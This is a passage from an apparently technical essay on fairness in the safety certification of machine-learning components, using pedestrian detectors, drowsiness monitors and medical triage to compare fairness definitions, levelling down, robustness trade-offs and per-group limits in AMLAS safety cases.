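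Demographic parity is more plausible for components that allocate something scarce, such as software that decides which patants get intensive care first. Even there, need is usually a better basis for comparison. Suppose a hospital has 30 beds for 100 older patients, of whom 40 urgently need one, and 100 younger patients, of whom 20 do. Demographic parity would give each group 15 beds, enough for 37.5% of the older patients in need and 75% of the younger ones. Equal opportunity would give 20 beds to older patients and 10 to younger ones, enough for half of those in need in each group. Demographic parity would be more attractive if the hospital suspected that its records understated one group's needs, because equal opportunity relies on those records to identify who is in need.

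Fairness definitions that all seem to require equally effective allocation can also be incompatible because they measure the benefit of treatment on different scales. Suppose intensive care raises survival from 50% to 80% for older patients and from 80% to 95% for younger ones. Older patients gain twice as many percentage points, but treatment prevents 60% of deaths among them and 75% among younger patients. Each group can therefore claim that the other benefits more. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves that such conflicts are general.

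Allocation also takes place over time, so decisions that are fair on average over the long run might still be unfair in a particular week. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes "fairness shields", which watch a sequence of decisions and make the least disruptive changes needed to keep the groups' results within a set limit by the end of a fixed period. In triage, however, each change would move a bed from one patient to another, and a certifier would have to ask whether the reason for the limit justified that.

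### Individual fairness as a robustness property

Individual fairness, which *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) traces to work by Dwork and colleagues in 2012, requires similar results for similar people. An engineer can treat this as a robustness requirement. Let x be an input, t a change that should make no difference, and M the component's score. The requirement is

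|M(x) − M(t(x))| ≤ ε

for every input in the operational design domain and every change on an agreed list, where ε is a small tolerance. For a pedestrian detector, the list might include changes to skin tone and clothing while the person's position and the light stay the same. When Yoldas and colleagues added a pedestrian's religion or disability to a description of a street scene, they were running a test of this kind.

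The hard part is deciding what counts as similar. Suppose a drowsiness monitor warns whenever a driver's eyes are open less than 7 millimetres. Someone whose eyes open 6 millimetres when fully awake will get constant warnings, while someone whose eyes open 10 millimetres will get none until their eyelids have drooped by 30%. Measuring eye closure relative to each driver's normal opening would treat both drivers alike. A robustness test would reveal the fault only if the test's designers had decided that eye size should make no difference.

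This approach fits certification well because engineers already test robustness. The requirement also does not depend on base rates, so the impossibility results do not apply to it. For models that engineers can express in logic, *Towards Formal Fairness in Machine Learning* shows how to turn fairness into a yes-or-no question that a logic solver can answer without sampling. A small model with a few named inputs is much easier to express in logic than one that processes camera images.

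But a detector can be consistent and still unsafe, for example if it misses everyone. The changes on the list also have to be realistic. Swapping "male" for "female" in a data record tests little because, as *Classification* explains, many slightly informative features can together reveal a person's group. Individual fairness is therefore most useful as a supplement to miss rates for each group, since it can reveal which change in a person's appearance causes a miss.

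### Groups defined by more than one characteristic

A component can meet its miss-rate limit for children and for wheelchair users but exceed it for children in wheelchairs. Suppose the limit is 2.5% for each group. The detector misses 19 of 950 children on foot (2%) and 6 of 50 children in wheelchairs (12%), so it misses 25 of 1,000 children, or 2.5%. It also misses 5 of 400 adults in wheelchairs, so it misses 11 of 450 wheelchair users, or 2.4%. It passes both tests, although it is six times as likely to miss a child in a wheelchair as a child on foot.

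Researchers call such combinations intersectional groups. For a detector, the remedy is to add children in wheelchairs to the groups that have their own limit. No mathematical conflict prevents this, but each further characteristic multiplies the number of groups. Dividing people by three age bands, two sexes, three ranges of skin tone and whether they use a wheelchair already makes 36 groups.

For components that classify people, combining characteristics such as sex and age makes the conflict between definitions worse. A group's base rate lies between those of its parts, so the largest difference between the parts is at least as large as the difference between the whole groups. In Wheaton and colleagues' survey, 5.0% of men and 3.0% of women had recently fallen asleep while driving, a gap of 2.0 percentage points. Among those aged 18 to 34, the figures were 6.9% and 3.5%, a gap of 3.4 points.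 A manufacturer that made its monitor's warnings equally reliable for all four combinations of sex and age would have to accept a larger spread in false alarm rates across those groups.

HSE's approach to choosing hypothetical persons can keep the list of groups manageable, and it would justify a separate test for children in wheelchairs. There may also be legal reasons to add a group, because a person can face discrimination as a member of a combined group even when neither characteristic alone explains it.

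### How close the definitions can come

The impossibility results concern exact equality, which no certifier would demand from a finite test. Some definitions can be satisfied exactly at the same time. *Maximal Fairness* (2023) examined seven measures for yes-or-no decisions about two groups and found 12 combinations that can be satisfied together, but not with any of the other measures added. Five of these combinations contain three measures and seven contain two.

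There are many more ways to satisfy several fairness definitions at once if small differences between groups are allowed. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) counted the combinations of error rates on a grid that give two groups nearly equal miss rates, false alarm rates and predictive values. Raising the permitted gap from zero to ten percentage points increased the number from 3,640 to 199,314. With a permitted gap of five points, the paper found many solutions as long as the groups' base rates differed by less than 20 points. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) likewise argues that the theory often overstates the trade-offs developers face.

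This result should be applied to safety with caution, for two reasons. First, when Bell and colleagues also looked for solutions in five real data sets, their program used the true outcomes to select people. This shows that a suitable set of decisions exists, but it doesn't show that a developer can train a model to make them. Second, they found fewer solutions when the condition was rare, as dangerous conditions usually are. In one Ukrainian school examination, where the outcome occurred for 4.3% of girls and 10.7% of boys, no selection met all the constraints.

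The other problem is the tolerance. If 70% of the drowsiness monitor's warnings were correct instead of 50%, with the same detection rate of 90%, its false alarm rates would be 4.3% and 0.8%. The gap of 3.5 points would satisfy a five-point tolerance, but the often-drowsy group would still get false alarms more than five times as often when alert. In fact, if detection and predictive value are equal, the ratio of the false alarm rates is always

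(0.10/0.90) / (0.02/0.98) ≈ 5.4

and stays there until the last false alarm disappears. Improving the monitor shrinks the gap in percentage points but does nothing to the ratio.

The same applies to a rare and dangerous error such as a missed pedestrian. The original braking detector, which missed 2% of adults and 5% of children, would pass a test that allows a five-point difference between groups. It would also pass the "four-fifths rule" from US employment law, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most favoured group's. Its detection rate for children is 97% of its rate for adults, even though it misses children two and a half times as often as adults. A certifier should therefore apply any ratio test to miss rates, and should not borrow tolerances from research on loans and school examinations.

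Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, calculate how much unfairness a useful component must allow. For yes-or-no decisions, their result is

|TPR − FPR| × |pₐ − p_b| ≤ ε + ρ

where ε is the gap between the groups' warning rates and ρ is the larger of the gaps in their detection and false alarm rates. A drowsiness monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10% in both groups has a ρ of zero, so its warning rates must differ by at least 0.8 × 0.08, or 6.4 percentage points. They differ by exactly that much, since the monitor gives warnings in 18% of one group's periods and 11.6% of the other's. The conflict between equal warnings and equal error rates is thus fairly mild here, while the conflict with predictive value is severe: 50% of the first group's warnings are correct, but only 16% of the second's.

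Although their main theorem looks more damaging for certification, it does not undermine a certificate for a narrow claim, such as the largest share of children the component may miss. They prove that if two groups differ at all in their data, a component can satisfy any finite list of fairness criteria and still violate another. But they count any difference between the groups as a possible violation, including harmless ones. Children are shorter than adults, so a criterion that compared average height in the image would be violated in every street scene. The theorem does support Know-Center's advice never to call an application fair without qualification.

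## Whether fairness and safety requirements conflict

A fairness requirement can make a component safer or more dangerous, depending on how the developer meets it. The original detector in the braking example misses 200 of 10,000 adults (2%) and 50 of 1,000 children (5%), or 250 people in all. Suppose the developer retrains it with more emphasis on children, and both groups then have a miss rate of 2.5%. The new version satisfies both parity and the overall limit of 2.5%, but it misses 275 people, because it misses 25 fewer children and 50 more adults. If the developer instead adds images of children and reduces their miss rate to 2% while the adult rate stays at 2%, the rates are also equal, and the total falls to 220.

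### Four rules for choosing a detector

A certifier could compare these versions by at least four rules. Two are exact parity and a per-group limit, here 2.5%. A worst-group rule favours the detector with the lowest miss rate for the group it serves worst, and a total-harm rule favours the detector that misses the fewest people. The table adds two more invented versions. One improves on the original for both groups, but unequally, and the other makes the groups equal by performing worse for adults.

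| Version | Adults missed | Children missed | Total missed | Exact parity | Limit of 2.5% per group | Worst group's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 (2%) | 50 (5%) | 250 | Fails | Fails | 5% |
| Equal at 2.5% | 250 (2.5%) | 25 (2.5%) | 275 | Passes | Passes | 2.5% |
| Equal at 2% | 200 (2%) | 20 (2%) | 220 | Passes | Passes | 2% |
| Better but unequal | 100 (1%) | 20 (2%) | 120 | Fails | Passes | 2% |
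| Equal at 5% | 500 (5%) | 50 (5%) | 550 | Passes | Fails | 5% |

If the developer can build any of the first three versions, no rule gives a reason to reject the one that is equal at 2%. If only the first two are possible, the total-harm rule favours the original and the other three rules favour the second. The second version misses two more adults for every child it no longer misses, so a certifier who prefers it must either consider a missed child at least twice as bad as a missed adult, or think that lowering each child's risk by 2.5 percentage points matters more than raising each adult's by half a point.

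Exact parity would rule out the unequal version, although it misses 100 fewer adults and no more children than the version that misses 2% of both groups. The unequal version would pass if a gap of one percentage point were permitted, but the developer would fail again after reducing the adult miss rate to 0.5%. A safety rule should not penalise a developer for protecting adults better when children are no worse off.

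The worst-group rule avoids this problem but can add many errors in one group to prevent a few in another. Suppose that, in a population of 10,000 adults and 1,000 children, one detector misses 2% of adults and 2.5% of children, and another misses 2.4% of both. The rule selects the second, which misses 40 more adults and one fewer child.

The best of these options is to combine two rules. The certifier first rejects any detector that exceeds the per-group limit, then prefers whichever remaining detector has the fewest total misses. HSE similarly combines a ceiling on individual risk with a duty to reduce the remaining risk. The combined rule selects the better but unequal version from the table. Its weakness is that the result depends heavily on the limit, and a 5% limit would let the original detector pass. Among detectors that meet the limit, the total mostly reflects misses of adults,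 who outnumber children ten to one in the test.

### Levelling down

The last version in the table is a case of levelling down, in which a developer reaches parity by making results worse for the better-served group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods do this. In their cancer-screening example, if software detects fewer cancers in one group, a developer can equalise the detection rates by missing more cancers in the other groups. Some patients then go untreated, and nobody in the first group is better off.

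An overall limit rules out only the worst cases of levelling down. The version with equal miss rates of 5% would fail a limit of 2.5%, but a developer could start from the better, unequal version and let the adult miss rate rise from 1% to 2%. The result would meet both the parity requirement and the overall limit while missing 100 more adults and bringing no benefit to children. The same detector would be a clear improvement on the original, so an assessor cannot recognise levelling down from the final figures alone and has to know what else the developer could have built.

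Levelling down happens because a parity measure includes only the difference between groups. Training can reduce that difference by making a model worse for one group, which is often easier than making it better for another. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, observed this in models that use census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They limited the difference between men's and women's average scores during training. In the simpler of their two models, the share of men predicted to earn more than $50,000 fell by 8.4 percentage points, while the share of women rose by only 1.0. Among people who did earn that much, the share the model correctly identified fell by 15.8 points for men and rose by 4.5 points for women.

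Defenders of parity can reply that some redistribution of risk is justified. Replacing the original detector with the one that is equal at 2.5% leaves adults worse off but children better off, so it is not pure levelling down. Adults may also have had an unearned advantage, if the original detector served them better only because its developer collected more images of them. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that making one group worse off might sometimes be justified, but find that researchers rarely do the measurement and analysis needed to justify it.

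The reply is more convincing when people compete for something, such as jobs, where selecting fewer men leaves more places for women. Missing an adult does not help a car detect a child. Redistribution makes sense for a detector only if its error rates for adults and children are technically linked, for example because a small model has to divide its limited capacity between the two groups.

A philosopher might still say that equality is good in itself, so the version equal at 5% is better than the original in one respect, even if it is worse overall. Most egalitarians hold such a mixed view and value welfare as well as equality, according to *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality* (Gustafsson, 2020). Gustafsson argues that the objection still leaves inequality very little weight if we measure it in a certain additive way. For example, suppose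 that one person in a population of a million is better off than everyone else, and that we measure inequality by adding up the differences between all pairs of people. Taking one unit of welfare from that person removes 999,999 units of inequality. To avoid calling this an improvement overall, we have to count a unit of inequality as no more than about a millionth as bad as the loss of a unit of welfare. For a product that protects millions of people, equality for its own sake would then hardly affect the decision.

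Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up" instead, by requiring a minimum rate for every group. A detection rate of at least 97.5% for every group is the same as the per-group limit of 2.5% on misses. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns that a rule can still level down if it requires equal shares of each group to reach an adequate level. A developer could meet such a rule by lowering the share in every group. A minimum for each group would prevent this.

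### Training against small disturbances

Some safety measures can widen the gap between groups. One is adversarial training, which makes a model robust to small input changes that could cause errors, such as slight alterations to an image. During training, a program searches for the small change that most increases the model's error, and the model learns from the altered image.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) found in *To be Robust or to be Fair* that adversarial training affected different kinds of image very unequally. They used a standard collection of small photographs in ten equal-sized classes. The training raised the error rate on unaltered photographs from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats, but only from 1.8% to 6.1% for cars. Before the training, an attack could make the model misclassify every photograph. Afterwards, attacks still succeeded on 82.7% of the cats but only 34.3% of the cars.

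Xu and colleagues explain this with two classes, one of which varies more than the other. Suppose a classifier uses a single measurement, which follows a bell curve centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 1 for an easy class, and one centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 2 for a hard class. The boundary that minimises the average error is at −0.34, and it misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard one. If an attacker can shift any measurement by 0.5 toward the other class, the best boundary moves to −0.08, as if the curves were centred on −1.5 and 1.5. On unaltered inputs, this boundary misclassifies 2.8% of the easy class and 14.9% of the hard one. The average error rises only from 8.5% to 8.8%, but the gap between the classes grows from about 7 percentage points to 12.

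More recent work mostly accepts this pattern and tries to correct it. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) attributes it to training that minimises the average risk and ignores the differences between classes. For example, cats resemble dogs, birds and deer, so a small change to an image can easily make a model mistake one for another. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) describes earlier findings that training against larger disturbances widens the spread between classes. *GF-Score* (2026) cites differences of more than 30 percentage points in robust accuracy and lists training methods developed since 2021 to reduce them.

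One such result suggests that the conflict is avoidable. In *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) improved how they labelled images during adversarial training. They report 53.5% better robustness and 5.7% less imbalance between classes, with higher accuracy on both altered and unaltered images than standard adversarial training.

All these results concern classes of object. A pedestrian detector might behave similarly if children, who appear small and are often partly hidden, are harder to separate from the background than adults, but results for cats and cars cannot establish that. Rivas and Frank compared men and women. Before any attack, men received positive predictions about 19 percentage points more often than women, and adversarial training left this gap almost unchanged. Under attack, the gap grew by 4.9 points in the simpler model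 and 5.6 in the other without adversarial training, but by only 0.7 and 0.6 points with it.

This improvement is in demographic parity, which is rarely the right measure for a safety component. The gap in detection rates, the closest equivalent to a gap in missed pedestrians, grew in both models, with and without attacks. In the simpler model, it grew from 12.2 to 17.3 percentage points on unaltered data. The detection gaps varied by four or five points between the three repetitions of the experiment, so the growth may be partly chance. A certifier who asks for adversarial training should at least ask for each group's miss rate before and after it.

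Fairness measures can also weaken robustness. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) explains that giving an under-represented group more influence in training can move the model's decision boundary closer to the training examples. A smaller disturbance can then cause an error, and the error may affect the group that the developer wanted to help.

### Rejecting uncertain inputs

Another common safety measure is to let a component withhold its answer when it is unsure. A device that reads scans, for example, might pass doubtful ones to a radiologist. If errors are more common among doubtful cases, the remaining answers will be more accurate on average.

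In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five image and text datasets. The models had learned misleading shortcuts, so they performed badly for groups in which those shortcuts failed. For example, a model that judged how two sentences relate relied too much on words such as "not". When the researchers let it decline to answer half of all cases, accuracy on the rest rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. Results improved for every group, but the gap between these two grew from 12 percentage points to 20.

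Rejection helps the worst-served group less because the model is often confident when it relies on a misleading shortcut, and a rejection rule removes confident errors last. When a model classified hair colour in celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model rejected more cases, because many of its mistakes were among its most confident predictions.

A model that reads chest X-rays could injure someone by performing worse for some patients than for others. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then performs worst for patients who have fluid but no tube, some of whom will not yet have been diagnosed. Having the model decline to classify more cases sometimes improved accuracy for these patients and sometimes reduced it.

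Jones and colleagues reduced the conflict considerably by training models to perform well for the worst-served group before allowing any rejection. Accuracy was then similar across groups, and rejecting doubtful cases improved it for every group. The developer needs group labels for the training data, but the finished component works without them. It makes sense to reduce the accuracy gap between groups before adding the rejection rule.

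A developer can also change the rejection rule. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), a model that predicts income rejected cases by uncertainty alone, and its miss rates for white men and black women differed by 40 percentage points. A rule that also rejected predictions with a high risk of unfairness reduced the largest difference between groups to 20 percentage points. That is still large, so a fairer rejection rule cannot replace a better model.

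Rejecting low-confidence cases creates another inequality. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that these rejections fall disproportionately on small subgroups. If a device passes 10% of most patients' scans to a radiologist but 30% of a minority group's scans, patients in that group will wait longer, although their results may be more accurate. In *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues argue that withholding uncertain predictions about credit or reoffending in the United Kingdom risks unlawful discrimination. They argue that showing these predictions with a warning is legally safer, though not free of risk, but they do not settle whether the warning improves decisions.

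Neither warning the driver nor disregarding an uncertain detection suits emergency braking. The driver has no time to consider a warning, and a system that disregards the detection does not brake. Its confidence threshold is therefore also a rejection rule, and detections of people who appear small or partly hidden are the most likely to fall below it.

### Monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs

Engineers may also add a monitor that raises an alarm when an input does not resemble the training data. This is a sensible precaution, because nobody knows how well the component performs on such inputs. But a person from a rare group may also differ enough from the training data to set off the alarm.

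Many monitors of this kind use an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. If x is the image and x̂ the reconstruction, the alarm depends on the size of the error:

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

The model can store only limited compressed information and uses most of that capacity for features that are common in the training images. It reconstructs rare features badly, so s(x) is large for people who have them.

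Livanos and Davidson (2024), in *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, measured the effect on about 63,000 photographs of faces. They tested two detection methods on two collections and compared how often each flagged people with and without a given feature, such as glasses or grey hair. In more than 70% of 222 comparisons, the higher rate was less than 1.2 times the lower, but there were large exceptions. In one collection, an autoencoder flagged people with beards 3.2 times as often as others, while the second method flagged them only 1.3 times as often. An assessor therefore cannot predict how a particular monitor will treat a group from the group's rarity alone. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024) reports worse results, with every type of detector it examined tending to disadvantage the underprivileged group.

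Medical results are more encouraging. In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) trained six methods on about 3,000 scans of healthy brains for each of two scan types. All six raised more false alarms for older people and for men. But the methods that detected disease better generally had less bias by age and sex, so a hospital that chose the best detector would probably also get one of the fairer ones. More training scans brought only modest improvements, which suggests the method matters more here than the amount of data.

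These were not monitors in a working vehicle, where the harm from an alarm depends on how the vehicle responds. Suppose a monitor flags most images of children in wheelchairs. If the car slows down, these children get extra protection and other road users are slightly delayed. If the monitor treats the image as a camera fault and switches off automatic braking, it removes protection from a group that already has little. An assessor needs to compare the miss rates of the whole system, including the monitor and the response to its alarms.

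### Fitting a model onto a small processor

The computer in a car is much less powerful than the ones that train its models. To make a detector run fast enough, developers may remove some of its parameters, store the others with less precision, or shrink the images. Each of these changes can affect groups unequally, because the program that selects the reduction usually minimizes the loss in average accuracy.

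Suppose a developer can remove either of two sets of parameters from the original detector. Removing the first would make it miss 10 more of the 10,000 adults, while removing the second would make it miss 8 more of the 1,000 children. A program that minimises total errors removes the second set. The overall miss rate rises only from 2.27% to 2.35%, well within the limit, but the rate for children rises from 5% to 5.8%.

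Smaller images create a gap more directly. In the earlier camera example, the detector reliably found people who were at least 50 pixels tall, which meant adults up to 35 metres away and children up to 22 metres away. If the developer halves the resolution and the detector still needs 50 pixels, these distances fall to 17.5 and 11 metres. At 40 km/h the car needs about 13 metres to stop. At full resolution it stops in time for both, but at half resolution it stops for the adult and hits the child at about 22 km/h.

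These figures are invented, and the real effect will depend on the model and the reduction method. Developers often test a large version first and reduce it later, so the certifier should require miss rates by group for the version that will run in the car.

### Separate thresholds for separate groups

If a gap arises when a score is turned into a decision, a developer may be able to reduce it without retraining the model. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, examined 117 chest X-ray models in two hospitals that recorded patients' race. In both hospitals, they found no significant difference between racial groups in how well the scores ranked images with a disease above images without it. But when they applied the same threshold to everyone, false alarm rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other.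 Among these models, the typical difference was 12 extra false alarms per 100 healthy images at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

The groups with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed disease. A shared threshold was in effect stricter for some groups than for others. Hundreds of further models showed the same pattern, even some whose developers had balanced the early training data by race.

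Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining, although they did not test a correction. Lowering the threshold for one group would detect more disease in that group but also cause more false alarms there. Other groups would be no worse off, so this kind of correction does not require levelling down. However, it treats people differently because of their group, which may need a legal justification.

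Treating groups differently requires the component to have information about each person's group when it makes its decision. A hospital may have this information in the patient's record. A car has no such record, and would have to classify a shape as a child before it had classified the shape as a person. Estimating age from a distance is unreliable, and the car would probably make the most errors on the children it already has trouble detecting.

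A car can lower its detection threshold without knowing who a pedestrian is. It could do so for short shapes at a given distance, or for every shape near a school. Either rule would help children but would also cause more unnecessary braking for dogs and litter bins. Developers of pedestrian detectors will usually have to close the gap in detection rates between groups through training or better sensors.

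### When a trade-off is real

A trade-off between two groups is real only if the developer has no available way to improve results for one without harming the other. Let a(d) and c(d) be the miss rates of design d for adults and children. Another design d′ is a clear improvement if

a(d′) ≤ a(d) and c(d′) ≤ c(d)

with at least one of the two strictly lower. As long as such a design is available, the developer of d has not reached a conflict between fairness and safety. Designs that no available alternative improves on in this way form what economists call the Pareto frontier.

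The comparison has to include false alarms. A developer could reduce misses for both groups by lowering the detection threshold, but the car would then brake unnecessarily more often, which would shift risk to the people behind it. The new design should therefore cause no more unnecessary braking than the old one.

Many designs can be made both fairer and safer. When Wilson and colleagues gave more weight to errors on darker-skinned pedestrians, scores at the stricter overlap threshold improved for both groups. Amerehi and Healy improved both robustness and balance through better labelling. A better sensor can also improve both fairness and safety. With twice the original resolution, the camera in the earlier example would detect an adult at 70 metres and a child at 44, and the car could stop for both from about 80 km/h.

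Once a developer has used up such improvements, closing the rest of the gap can greatly reduce accuracy. In Rivas and Frank's simpler model, reducing the difference in positive predictions under attack from 19.2 to 9.2 percentage points lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of positive and negative cases that a model gets right) by 4.6 points. Reducing the difference further, to 0.3 points, lowered balanced accuracy by another 8.3 points, to 59%, when guessing would give 50%. Per point, the second reduction lowered balanced accuracy about twice as much as the first. The other model showed a similar pattern.

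Even this does not prove a trade-off. Rivas and Frank describe their results as a path through five tested settings, not as the best that any method could achieve, and they did not compare their method with other ways of enforcing fairness. A manufacturer who tried one technique and found that results for adults got worse would have even weaker evidence. The certifier should ask what else the manufacturer tried, such as adding images of children, using a better camera or lowering speeds where children are common, and how each measure changed the results for both groups.

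A better design will often exist, but it will have drawbacks. A second camera makes the car more expensive, and a lower speed near schools makes the journey longer. The manufacturer should describe this as a conflict between protection and expense or journey time, not as a choice between children and adults. Safety engineers already settle such conflicts by asking what is reasonably practicable.

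Some trade-offs will remain. If the developer has tried every reasonable measure and can build only the original detector or the one with a 2.5% miss rate for every group, a per-group limit of 2.5% requires the second. The limit then results in 25 additional misses in every 11,000 encounters like those in the test, and whoever sets it should know that figure beforehand.

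## How to write a fairness requirement into a safety case

A per-group limit affects certification only if the developer has to argue that the component meets it and show the evidence. Safety engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The diagram can include the limit on how often the component fails to detect children alongside the requirements on brake failures and sensor faults, and an assessor can trace the argument for that limit from the top claim to a test report.

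### Goal Structuring Notation

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the notation's main elements. A goal is a claim, such as "the braking system is acceptably safe on urban roads in daylight". A strategy explains how the developer divides a goal into smaller ones, for example by taking each hazard in turn. Context sets the conditions and defines terms, such as the age at which a child becomes an adult. An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving, and a justification gives the reason for a choice. Each branch ends in evidence, which the notation calls a "solution".

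The choice of strategy determines whether groups of people appear in the argument at all. If the developer divides the top goal only by weather and road type, every smaller goal concerns pedestrians in general, and an average over adults and children can serve as evidence. If the developer also divides it by group, the average no longer supports the goal for children. For the braking system, part of the argument might look like this:

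- Goal 1: the detector's misses do not create an unacceptable risk for any group of pedestrians.
  - Context: urban roads in daylight, and a definition of each group.
  - Assumption: how often drivers brake in time when the detector misses someone.
  - Strategy: argue over each group, and then over the choice of groups.
    - Goal 2: the detector misses no more than 2.5% of adults. Evidence: test report for adults.
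    - Goal 3: the detector misses no more than 2.5% of children. Evidence: test report for children.
    - Goal 4: the detector misses no more than 2.5% of wheelchair users. Evidence: test report for wheelchair users.
    - Goal 5: the list of groups is sufficient. Evidence: hazard analysis, crash records and notes of consultations.

Goal 5 is the easiest to forget. Without it, a developer could complete the argument by testing the detector only on groups it already detects easily.

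### From the hazard to a limit for each group

In each of the six stages of AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), the developer fills in a reusable pattern to produce part of the GSN argument. The patterns have blanks for the component, its environment and its requirements, but none for groups of people, so the developer has to add those blanks.

In the first stage, the developer sets the scope by describing the component, the system around it and the conditions of use, and by identifying the safety requirements that the component must meet. The argument assumes that the engineers who analysed the whole system found the right requirements. If they never considered children as a separate group, the later stages are unlikely to correct the omission.

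Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a detector of stop signs. The developer first decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. Dividing that number by the number of signs in 1,000 miles gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The developer then considers how many images the camera takes of each sign and the car's stopping distance. In their example, the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it, and report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of images.

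The same steps work for the braking system. The hazard is that the car does not brake for a child in its path. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the driver and the system together may fail to brake in time in no more than 0.75% of encounters with any group. If m is the detector's miss rate and b is the share of missed people for whom the driver brakes in time, the requirement is

m × (1 − b) ≤ 0.75%

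In the earlier example, drivers braked in time for 70% of missed children and 90% of missed adults. The detector is therefore allowed to miss up to 2.5% of children and 7.5% of adults. But the original detector already misses only 2% of adults, so the duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable justifies a limit of 2.5% for adults too. For wheelchair users, the developer might have no estimate of b. The cautious choice is zero, which lowers their limit to 0.75%. Suppose a study of drivers supports an estimate of 70% for wheelchair users as well, so that the 2.5% limit applies to every group.

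In the second stage, the developer translates these requirements into terms that suit a learned model. Under AMLAS, these are requirements on performance and on robustness, meaning the range of conditions in which the performance must hold. For the stop signs, Paterson and colleagues combine missed signs, false alarms and badly placed boxes into one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90 across stated levels of rain, fog, glare and damage. They acknowledge that a single threshold can rarely represent safety. This combined score would be an especially poor choice for detecting children, because well-placed boxes could offset missed people.

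*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) proposes attaching a bounded set of operating conditions to each performance requirement, so that testers can check one slice of the conditions at a time, such as partly hidden children in rain. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes earlier work that treats a pedestrian detector's requirement as a contract, in which the component guarantees a level of performance if its inputs satisfy certain assumptions. An assessor should read those assumptions closely, because an assumption that pedestrians are at least 1.3 metres tall, for example, would exclude most young children from the guarantee.

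The table compares a vague requirement with one that an assessor could check.

| | Vague requirement | Checkable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The detector shall be unbiased | The detector shall miss no more than 2.5% of the people in the car's path in each listed group |
| Groups | None | Adults on foot, children on foot, adults in wheelchairs, children in wheelchairs |
| Meaning of a miss | None | The detector has not reported the person in three consecutive images by the time the car is 20 metres away |
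| Conditions | None | Urban roads in daylight, up to 50 km/h, dry or raining, with up to half the body hidden |
| Confidence | None | 95% confidence, for each group separately, that the true miss rate is within the limit |
| False alarms | None | At most one unnecessary emergency stop in 10,000 kilometres |
| Evidence | Any statement about bias | An independent test of the version that will run in the car, with results for each group |

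A developer could claim to meet the vague requirement by collecting equal numbers of images or sending staff on a course, and an assessor would have no basis for disagreeing.

The details of the checkable version affect groups differently. The car needs 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so the detector must report a person by 20 metres. The camera in the earlier example reliably found adults at 35 metres but children only at 22, which leaves the detector about a seventh of a second to spare for a child. The confidence level matters most for small groups. A detector that missed 20 of 1,000 children would have a measured miss rate of 2%, but it would fail because the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.9%. To pass, it could miss no more than 16 of the 1,000.

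### Data, training, verification and deployment

The third stage of AMLAS concerns data, which should be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Complete data include every realistic combination of the listed conditions, so the developer needs images of half-hidden children in rain, not only separate images of children and of rain. Balanced data include enough examples of each class. In the stop-sign example, the data contained few signs warning of particular animals, and the developers merged these signs into one class. Merging adults, children and wheelchair users into the class "pedestrian" would also balance the data, but the developer could no longer count the misses for each group.

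Developers often fill gaps in their training data with synthetic images. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built a pedestrian braking system in a simulator and published a complete AMLAS safety case for its learned component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They warn that simulated training data are least valid as negative examples, the images that contain no pedestrian. Synthetic images of children may therefore help a detector learn, but simulated images are weak evidence that the car will not brake for objects such as litter bins.

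In the fourth stage, the developer trains many candidate models, tests them and selects one. Borg and colleagues found that the scoring formula contains essential trade-offs, so the whole team needs to agree on it. A formula that counts only total misses would rank the original braking detector above the version that misses almost equal shares of adults and children. The team can avoid this by applying the per-group limit before comparing totals. AMLAS requires a log of such decisions, where an assessor can see what the team gave up.

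The fifth stage is verification, on data not used in training. Under AMLAS, these data should over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause problems and need not match the mix found on the road, so testers can include as many children as adults. If they also include unusually many difficult scenes, the measured miss rate will be higher than the rate on the road, and they will have to weight the scenes by how common they are or accept a stricter test. Formal proofs can supplement testing for some small changes to an image.

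The sixth stage covers deployment. Fitting the model onto the car's computer can affect groups unequally, so the developer repeats the verification tests on that computer, with separate results for each group.

Monitoring then continues for as long as the system is in use. A car cannot log a child it never detected, but it can log each time the driver braked hard and the system did not, and staff can later identify who was in the road. Monitoring may also show that the original analysis was incomplete. Paterson and colleagues mention an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer whose hazard analysis was re-evaluated after clinical use revealed hazardous conditions that nobody had identified during design.

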